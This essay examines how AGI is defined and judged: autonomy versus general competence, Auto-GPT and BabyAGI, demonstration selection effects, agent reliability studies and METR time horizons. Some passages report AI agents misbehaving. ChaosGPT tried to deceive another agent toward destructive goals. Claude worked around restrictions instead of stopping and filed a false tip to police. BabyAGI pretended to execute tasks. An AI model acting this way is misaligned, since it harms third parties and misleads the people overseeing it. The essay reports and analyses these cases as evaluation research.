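Several researchers who want to keep the term say that today's systems still lack something essential. They don't agree on what it is.

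Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, emphasizes efficient learning. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet. It would be "much more compact than us" and would have "read far less than us". Chollet makes the same complaint about training data, and it is a serious one. But Bach's version is too strict as a requirement for AGI, because a person could not meet it either. A mind that learns much better than people from less material would be superhuman in at least that respect.

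Some critics instead want a system that keeps learning after its developers have finished training it. The interviewer in Stratechery suggested to Brockman that current agents only seem to learn because they can write things down. Brockman thinks it doesn't matter whether a system stores a memory in its internal numbers or in a file of notes, as long as it adapts to what the user needs. He found it "quite amazing" how much progress the notes had allowed. His argument is the stronger one if AGI is about what a system can do. But someone who has spent ten years as a nurse has learned more than they could write in a notebook, and it isn't clear that an agent's notes can capture that kind of learning in practice.

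Goertzel doubts Astra's originality. He had been using it and told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is hardly an objection, since a system that could do everything an experienced researcher can would count as AGI under most definitions. The claim about creativity has become harder to defend, at least in mathematics, where AI systems have now solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. A defender of Goertzel could answer that solving a well-known problem is different from thinking of a new question worth asking, and there is much less evidence that AI systems can do the latter.

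Marcus has focused on reliability and knowledge of the world. In December 2025, at an event covered in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he called language models useful but said they would probably never deliver the revolution that developers had promised. By his own account, Astra then supplied something he had said was missing. He can still consistently deny that Astra is AGI by holding that world models are necessary but not sufficient. But Astra makes his pessimism about language-model companies look less secure.

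Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, offered a simpler check. He told Information Age he was confident that there were "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He may well be right, but this was a prediction and he named no example. How often such failures occur also matters. One silly mistake would matter little under a definition that requires a system to do most tasks, while failures in every third job would make the system useless to an employer.

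### Is general intelligence a real property?

Others think the question has no answer because nothing has general intelligence, including people. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that general intelligence, natural or artificial, doesn't exist, and that minds instead have various abilities, some of which conflict. Children, for instance, explore more widely than adults but are worse at getting things done. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, told the radio programme Science Friday that people have "very specific kinds of intelligence" suited to their environments. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has also said that human intelligence is too specialised to call general.

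Old predictions about AI give this view some support. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites a 1970 prediction by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". These activities have little in common except that people do them. If "general" means only that, it describes human life rather than a property that a machine could have more or less of.

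Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nobody is good at every possible task, but people can learn an enormous range of them, and "general" can refer to that range. Chollet addresses the problem in a similar way, by testing machines only on tasks that people can learn.

That reply saves the concept, but it makes AGI a comparison with one species, so there is no natural line for a machine to cross. Goertzel accepts this, telling Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". An arbitrary line can still be useful, as the legal age of adulthood is, but someone has to draw it in a definite place, and no one has the authority to do that for AGI.

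### Is AGI a useful milestone?

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, argued that reaching AGI, by any definition, would not suddenly change AI's effect on the world, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, and laws and habits also change slowly. They also argued that governments and companies would not know what to do differently if AGI were announced.

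Financial markets in September behaved roughly as this view would suggest. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide and that the best one is real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates, so investors who expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year would push them to nearly 10%. Real rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but they hardly moved when Astra was released. Halperin also cited a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields had fallen on average by over a tenth of a point around major model releases.

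This is evidence about what investors expect, and they could be wrong. It also fits both the view that Astra was not AGI and the view that it was but growth would be slow anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this difference hardly matters.

The best reply is that institutions need thresholds. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI has no force unless people can tell when a rival is close. But Astra's release suggests that narrower thresholds work better. OpenAI's internal policy classes a model as "critical" for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reported that Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI reportedly slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest capabilities to a small group of testers, while calling Astra AGI led to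 no comparable decision.

### Moving and lowering the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. In this long-standing pattern, known as the AI effect, people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Musser describes how the field redrew the boundary between human and machine after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared.

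This is partly prejudice in favour of people and partly ordinary learning from evidence. After Deep Blue showed that a machine could master chess and do nothing else, it would have been foolish to keep using chess as a test of general intelligence. But the same reasoning can become an excuse if a critic decides after every success that the test was a bad one.

Forrester makes the charge against Marcus in particular. Marcus helped write the "well-educated adult" definition with Hendrycks and colleagues, and Forrester complains that he then shifted to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint about difficulty is justified, but Forrester has the order of events wrong, because the bet on those tasks came almost a year before the definition. When Astra appeared, Marcus already had both standards in circulation, and he used the harder one.

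The opposite charge is that companies lower the standard for AGI to match their products. OpenAI's Charter required systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Eight years later its president, Brockman, was speaking of an "era" and a "spiritual concept", and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI. Brockman explained that he had expected AGI to come at one recognisable moment, but that it came in "bits and pieces" instead. A vaguer term might therefore be more accurate. Huang has less excuse, because he set a clear standard in March and ignored it in September.

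Neither charge would be convincing if people wrote down their standard before seeing the results and then kept to it. Whatever its other faults, the bet between Marcus and Brundage does this by fixing the tasks, the pass mark and the deadline in advance.

### How to judge a definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) treats the choice of definition as a problem of public decision-making. It offers a procedure for a government or other body that has to decide whether someone else's definition is fit for public use, and doesn't propose a definition of its own.

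The user of Aguilera Briones's procedure first sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement, such as performing a task, replacing a worker or learning a skill efficiently. Aguilera Briones argues that these are different quantities, so more test results won't make the definitions agree. The user then rates each definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public claim. The user has to treat every definition the same way and spell out the choices it leaves unstated. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help and effort to allow.

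Aguilera Briones checked which definitions of AGI support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definitions based on task performance supported it. Levels of AGI, the ten-domain test and Chollet's approach did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The claim sounds stronger than it is because "a well-educated adult" suggests a demanding standard, while "many" tasks is an easy one to meet. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so other people might get different results.

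The more original part is an audit of who wrote a definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, who checks that certification from outside, and who may change the rules. The table applies this audit to Huang's definition and to the terms OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025.

| Question | Huang's definition (March 2026) | OpenAI and Microsoft (October 2025) |
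|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The head of a chipmaker | The two companies |
| Who has an interest? | Nvidia, as supplier and investor | OpenAI in an early verdict, Microsoft in a late one |
| Who certifies? | No one | OpenAI, by declaring AGI |
| Who checks? | No one | An independent panel |
| Who can change it? | Huang, at any time | The two companies together |

The contract provides for a much better audit than Huang's definition does, because each company had a reason to watch the other and outsiders would have made the final decision. But the public could apply only Huang's definition. Anyone can find out whether an AI has built a billion-dollar company, whereas the companies never published the standard their panel was supposed to use.

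## Autonomy and general competence are different properties

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that are both "highly autonomous" and better than people at most economically valuable work. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human direction, approval or correction. General competence is the ability to do many different kinds of task well, including unfamiliar ones. A video of an agent clicking through websites by itself mostly shows autonomy, and viewers have to infer its general competence.

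Either property can change while the other stays the same. If the invoice agent's harness required the user's approval before the agent opened each file, the agent would lose most of its autonomy, but its sums would be no worse. Someone could also connect a much weaker model to the same folder and leave it running all night, which would reduce the agent's competence but not its autonomy.

### Scales of autonomy

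Morris and colleagues, whose Levels of AGI rate performance and generality, have a separate scale for autonomy. The last column shows how able they think a system would probably have to be before people could successfully use it in that way. (Exceptional is their newer name for the Virtuoso level.)

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Ability it probably requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | – |
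| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | AI-led scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
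| 5: Agent | The AI works alone | Fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues hold that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without determining which one people choose. A company that had built an AGI might still use it only as a consultant. Their scale is less clear about the opposite case, a poor system that runs without supervision. They assume that an AI at level 5, the top level, acts as people want and knows when to consult them, which already takes a good deal of competence.

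Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate the two more strictly. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the level can change while the model stays the same, they imagine one agent, with the same tools throughout, helping someone understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. An operator plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. If the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the plan and does the reading, and the user comments and answers questions.

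They also describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it runs in the background all day, doing huge numbers of sums unsupervised, it is highly autonomous even though it can do little besides arithmetic. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same distinction to organisations that use agents. It rates an agent's abilities on five levels, but treats the rating as only one consideration in deciding how much the agent may do alone.

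### Four dimensions of an agent

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the generality of AI agents on a scale from 0 to 5. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, which they adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the user dictates | Cannot do any task |
| 1 | Does one task automatically, while the user directly oversees the rest | Masters one task, such as a single game |
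| 2 | Does a range of tasks, but the user must be ready to take over | Masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone, with the user's input on critical decisions | Works in several domains that need different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances | Works in most domains of human mental activity |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Does every mental task that people can |

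They add two more dimensions, efficacy and goal complexity. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, and it counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple aim to breaking a large aim into many parts and balancing them. An agent's profile consists of its ratings on all four dimensions.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
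|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general, because it drives in traffic without a human driver and does nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on every property except generality. These ratings are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgements, and the rating levels are so broad that they could hide a real difference in generality between the two models.

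The autonomy scale is also flawed because its lower levels measure breadth, which the generality scale already measures. These levels count how many tasks a system does alone, so a system that does a single task with no supervision gets only a 1. It would be better if the autonomy scale measured how much of its own job a system does without help.

### Definitions with and without autonomy

Gubrud's definition of AGI didn't require a system to direct itself, while Pennachin and Goertzel's did, and later definitions also differ on this. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets minimum scores for both autonomy and generality. The definition that Morris and colleagues credit to Legg and Goertzel, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, doesn't mention autonomy. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan's definition doesn't mention it either, and requires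 a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

Suppose a system could do any office job, but its developer made it ask permission before every action. It would be AGI under Legg and Goertzel's definition. Under the Charter's definition, it depends on whether "highly autonomous" describes how the system runs or how it could run. If it describes how the system runs, the developer could turn the system into AGI by removing the permission requirement. If it describes how the system could run, the phrase adds little to the definition, because a system that outperforms people at most jobs must already be able to work alone.

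An autonomy requirement excludes a system that succeeds only because someone keeps correcting it, but so would a fair test of competence, because that person is supplying part of the competence. As with cost, it seems better to leave autonomy out of the definition and report it separately.

### Five test cases

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A thermostat meets this definition because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on and off. It can run for twenty years without anyone approving its actions, but it has only one task and can't learn another.

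Without help, a robot vacuum cleaner can find its way around furniture, back out of corners, return to its charger when the battery runs low, and recover from some of its own mistakes. But these abilities only help it clean floors, and it can't wash dishes.

A chess engine chooses every move itself and plays better than any human, but it can't do anything else. Judging intelligence by the quality of unaided decisions would ignore this limitation and rank the engine above every human.

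A chatbot with no tools can be broadly competent but have little autonomy. It can draft a contract, explain a blood test and find the error in a page of code, but it does nothing until someone types a message, and it can't send the contract to anyone.

The last case is a human expert who acts only when asked, such as a retired engineer who answers former colleagues' questions but never volunteers advice. Nobody would think this makes the engineer less intelligent, and unlike the chatbot, the engineer could take charge of a project. A system may have little autonomy because it can't work alone or because nobody lets it, and an observer who only sees it answering questions can't tell which reason applies.

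### What long unsupervised work requires

A good reply to these examples is that working alone for a long time usually requires abilities that are useful in almost any job. A thermostat can run for twenty years without them because its job never changes, but most work does change. Someone who spends three weeks moving a company's accounts to new software has to make a plan, keep track of what is finished, notice mistakes and learn how the software behaves. An agent that did this work alone would need the same abilities. Weng (2023) lists similar components for an agent built on a language model, including planning, memory, tools and the ability to criticise and correct its own past actions.

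Success in a long job is better evidence of error recovery than success in a short one. Suppose a job has 50 steps, an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The agent would succeed in about 36% of its attempts (0.98^50). If it caught and repaired nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the agent would succeed about 90% of the time.

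Sustained autonomy is some evidence of general competence if the agent finishes the work and the work is varied. Hours of activity alone are very weak evidence, because a program can run that long while repeating a single task, such as renaming files.

A competent worker also knows when to stop and ask. On the L0 to L5 scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), an agent reaches L3 only if it can decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) rates the agents in its study at L2. They could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

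### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Two programs from the spring of 2023 show how much autonomy an agent can have without much competence. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer, released Auto-GPT on March 30. The first version of BabyAGI dates to March 28, according to the instructions for *babyagi*. Its creator, the investor Yohei Nakajima, wanted to see whether GPT-4 could run a company by itself, according to Kahn (2023) in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* A friend who saw his post about the prototype called it "babyAGI", and the name stuck, although Kahn wrote that it was "definitely not AGI". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* later put programs like Auto-GPT at level 1 of 4 and reserved the label "Baby AGI" for level 3.

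Auto-GPT worked as follows:

1. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals.
2. The harness sent the model the goals, a list of available commands and a record of earlier steps.
3. The model filled in a form with the headings "thoughts", "reasoning", "plan", "criticism" and "next action".
4. The harness showed the form to the user and waited for approval.
5. The harness ran the command, added the result to the record and returned to the second step.

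Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, shows one such step from an agent meant to build a to-do list website. The agent planned to check for updates to a programming tool and then start on the site. The model wrote "None" under "criticism", and its next action was a Google search for the tool's latest version.

By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve its actions. The user could type "y" to allow one action or "y -50" to allow the next fifty, or use a "continuous" mode that skipped approval. By Feng and colleagues' definition, an agent that has to consult its user before every action has little autonomy, so Auto-GPT had little by default. In continuous mode the user became an observer, but the model was no more competent than before.

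BabyAGI's loop was simpler. The program took the first task from a list, sent it to the model, stored the result, and prompted the model to add new tasks based on that result and put the list in order. Then it started again. *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, Nakajima's description of the system, written by GPT-4 from the code, warned that the list might grow faster than the agent could complete it and that the agent might neglect essential tasks. The original version didn't act on its tasks. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, says that this version could "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

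The harness supplied much of the appearance of self-direction in both programs. After the user typed a goal, the screen filled with plans and decisions, many in the first person, with no further human input. Auto-GPT produced "criticism" because the form it filled in had a field for it. The harness kept the goal in view by inserting it again at every step, and the program continued because its code ran in a loop.

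### An attempt at a weather report

LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide for developers, includes the output of two runs. In the first, an agent with no tools had to produce a weather report for San Francisco, and LangChain limited it to three steps. The model first wrote a to-do list, which the program expanded to eleven tasks, including a forecast for the next three months. The second task was to check the temperature, but the model produced only a plan to use an online weather service, which it couldn't access. For the third, it gave advice about sunscreen and a UV index of 5, which it must have made up. By then the report itself was last on the list, and the run ended without one.

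For the second run, LangChain added a search tool and allowed ten steps. The first result was a short weather report: sunny, 70 degrees Fahrenheit, light winds. A person would have stopped there, but the program added eight more tasks. The model's answers to two of them referred to graphs it had no tool to draw. A search for rainfall returned "7-hour rain and snow with 24-hour rain accumulation", which looks like the menu of a weather website. The program reported the average wind speed for the past month as 3.2 metres per second at the fifth step and 2.7 at the tenth. The run stopped because it reached the step limit, with tasks still on the list.

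Two runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but LangChain published them to show developers how to use the program, so it had no reason to pick bad ones. Someone who saw only the growing list of sensible-looking tasks could easily have thought the work was going well.

### What users found

Auto-GPT's users reported similar problems. Xiao mentions several whose agents were still stuck in a loop after running all night. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* noted that such agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the limited amount of text the model could take in at once. This limit may well lead an agent to repeat a step because it has lost the record of doing it.

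The loops also cost money. Xiao estimated about 29 cents for a step that used the model's full capacity, or $14.40 for a small task of 50 steps. The total is probably too high, since not every step would use the full capacity. But the agent kept no reusable method, so a user who had paid for a Christmas recipe would have to pay for the whole process again to get one for Thanksgiving.

These complaints are mostly anecdotes, as are the successes. Kahn describes videos of people using the programs to look for sales leads, and reports that others used them to prepare podcasts or to write and debug software. According to Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could*, some users got BabyAGI to simplify and test code, but only with "quite a lot of handholding", so those successes depended partly on the users.

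ChaosGPT, the most notorious use of Auto-GPT, ran in continuous mode. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reported that a user had given it goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The agent searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found an article about a Soviet nuclear bomb, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers. It started a second AI agent to help with the research, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT tried to get its help with deceptive instructions, failed, and went back to Google. When Vice published its article, the agent's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

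Agents have become far more capable since then. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, with a harness that preserved its reasoning. To do this, it had to explore and change plans, which BabyAGI did badly or not at all. Claude Fable 5 did acceptable work on about one in six of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. These results are much better evidence of competence than a video of an agent at work, because the testers chose the tasks and counted the failures.

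An agent can do harm without broad abilities if it has access to something important and nobody is checking its actions. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Doing this required little more ability than filling in a form.

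### Why people see a mind in an agent

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a rectangle with a door-like opening. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in terms of shapes. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, and often described the large triangle as a bully who chased the other two. Movement that resembled chasing and hiding was enough to suggest intentions, even without faces or speech.

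Words alone can have the same effect. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning the user's own words into a reply. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "please go on". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. People now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding because of how it talks.

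The effect occurs even when people know they are dealing with a program. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite 1994 work by Clifford Nass and colleagues, who found that people apply social rules to computers they know aren't human. Researchers also use human terms for agents. *Agents of Chaos* uses names such as Ash and Mira and personal pronouns for its agents, while explaining that this is only for convenience.

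In everyday life, the inference is sensible. A colleague who says "I will check the current temperature" nearly always intends to do so, and usually reports the temperature afterwards. BabyAGI's model produced almost the same sentence without being able to check anything. An agent like Auto-GPT combines the cues from both cases, since it describes its aims and then visibly does things that seem to serve them.

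Still, describing a machine in terms of goals is sometimes justified. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as if it wanted to win and knew the rules. By that standard, the description is justified if it predicts what the machine will do. Someone who assumed that BabyAGI wanted to write a weather report would have expected the first run to produce a report and the second to stop after one step.

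## Why one visible success says little about general ability

A viewer who doesn't read intentions into an agent still has to decide how much its success proves. Suppose someone posts a video of an agent that plans a week's holiday, finds the flights and fills in the booking forms without a mistake. Some people would take this as a sign that AGI is close. The argument that they shouldn't has four premises:

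1. Selection: viewers mostly see successes, because people seldom post failures.
2. Choice of task: the presenter picked the task, so it may be easier for the agent than most tasks are.
3. Reliability: an agent that succeeded once may fail the next time.
4. Breadth: an agent that does one kind of task well may be poor at others.

If these are true, the video should hardly change anyone's estimate of the agent's general competence. Some can be true when others aren't. For example, a presenter who announces a single live attempt beforehand can't hide a failed attempt, but still chose the task, and the audience still sees only one task done once.

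### How much selection matters

Suppose a weak system completes a task in 2% of attempts and a strong one in 90%, and a viewer doesn't know which is in the video. If the presenter announced one attempt in advance and it succeeded, that result was 45 times as likely with the strong system (0.90 ÷ 0.02). The viewer should multiply their earlier odds by this ratio. If they had given the strong system a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, their new odds should be 45 to 9, or about 83%.

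Suppose that 100 people try the task and post only their successes. The weak system has a 0.98^100, or about 13%, chance of failing every time, so it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The strong system is almost certain to succeed at least once. A posted success is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.87) with the strong system as with the weak one, and it should raise the viewer's belief that the system is strong from 10% to about 11%.

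| Attempts behind the post | Chance of a success from the weak system | Ratio in favour of the strong system | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45 | 83% |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 | 38% |
| 100 | 87% | 1.15 | 11% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 10% |

The video could be identical in every row, so watching it more carefully won't help. The viewer needs to know the number of attempts, which an informal demonstration doesn't include.

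The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't make the next more likely. This could be badly wrong if all 100 people set the same task. The weak system might always succeed on 2% of tasks and always fail on the rest. Then 100 attempts at one task would provide no more evidence than a single attempt, and a success would keep its full ratio of 45 to 1. Real agents are somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent using GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table therefore exaggerates the effect of selection when everyone tries the same thing. It is more accurate when people try different things, as they probably do when a new product comes out.

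### The presenter's choice of task

The GPT-5 results also suggest how much a presenter can gain by choosing the task. The agent succeeded on roughly half its runs overall, but it completed a third of the tasks every time. A presenter who had tested the tasks privately could have shown only that third, and the agent would have looked flawless even in repeated live demonstrations.

Suppose one system can do 5% of office tasks and another can do 90%. The second is 18 times as likely to succeed at a task drawn at random, so a success is evidence that the system being shown is the broader one. A success provides no such evidence if the presenter picks a task that both systems can do.

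Even honest demonstrators tend to choose a task they know the software can handle. Tasks that make good videos also usually have a clear beginning and an obvious result, while a lot of paid work has neither. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically.

Viewers may also misjudge how hard the task was if they go by how long it would take a person, which is a poor guide for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. A task that would take someone half an hour may therefore be little harder for an agent than one that would take three minutes.

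### Success once and success every time

An agent that succeeds in 60% of its runs can look excellent or useless, depending on whether it must succeed once or every time. Over eight independent runs of a task, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4^8) and a 1.7% chance of succeeding in all eight (0.6^8). Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k respectively, where k is the number of runs.

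| Success rate per run | At least one success in 8 runs | Success in all 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |

The three agents are practically the same in the middle column, which is the only one that matters to a presenter who needs one good recording. The last column matters more if a business lets an agent handle eight refunds unsupervised.

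In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently agents behave. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Each agent tried every task five times.

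The researchers then changed things that shouldn't matter much. They gave each request in five different wordings, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered formats, for instance by writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost
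- robustness, or how well the agent copes with faults, new formats and rewording
- predictability, or how well its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the harm is

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to the reliability premise. It is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others scores 1. An agent that succeeds in 60% of its runs at every task has the same success rate but scores 0.04. The first agent is much easier to use, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

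Success rates rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, so an agent that could do a task often failed when it tried again. Most agents handled broken tools well, but several did much worse on GAIA when the same request was reworded. The success shown in a demonstration video may therefore depend on the exact wording the presenter used.

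Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them whether it has succeeded. Newer models were better at estimating their average success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the latest were worse. For example, an agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time estimates its average perfectly, but its user can't tell from those reports which answers to check.

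Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Some of the smaller models' consistency could also come from failing the same tasks every time, since the published formula gives a score of 1 even to an agent that fails every task on every attempt.

The study has other limits. It predates GPT-6 Astra, and it used only one harness for each benchmark, which could matter a lot given how much the harness changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Its results may also make the agents look better than they are, because the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output wherever they could.

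A model that never fails is perfectly consistent, so some people would object that reliability is just capability under another name. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The reliability premise loses most of its force once success rates get close to 100%, but a viewer can't tell from one successful run that a model's success rate is that high.

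### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which combines an agent's success rate with the difficulty of the task. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an agent can complete in half of its attempts. The 80% horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds in 80% of attempts.

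To find these lengths, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, and agents usually finish several times faster.

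A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In August 2025, METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. To succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the model needed tasks less than a fifth as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

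Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's latest results appeared on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate, but METR usually leads with the 50% horizon. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had put the chance of a horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year at only one in five.

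The trend is much better established than any single figure. Cotra's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the available tasks were still hard for the model. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The November tasks are longer, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are also estimates.

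The figures are far lower for 80% success on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own employees' use of agents. The 80% horizons came to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, by Faisal's account. Naam's extrapolations from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is rough, since it converts one benchmark index into METR's scale, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But those problems would have to be very large to explain a factor of more than 30. Agents may finish week-long tasks even if a company can depend on them only for ordinary tasks of about a quarter of an hour.

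### From one task to many

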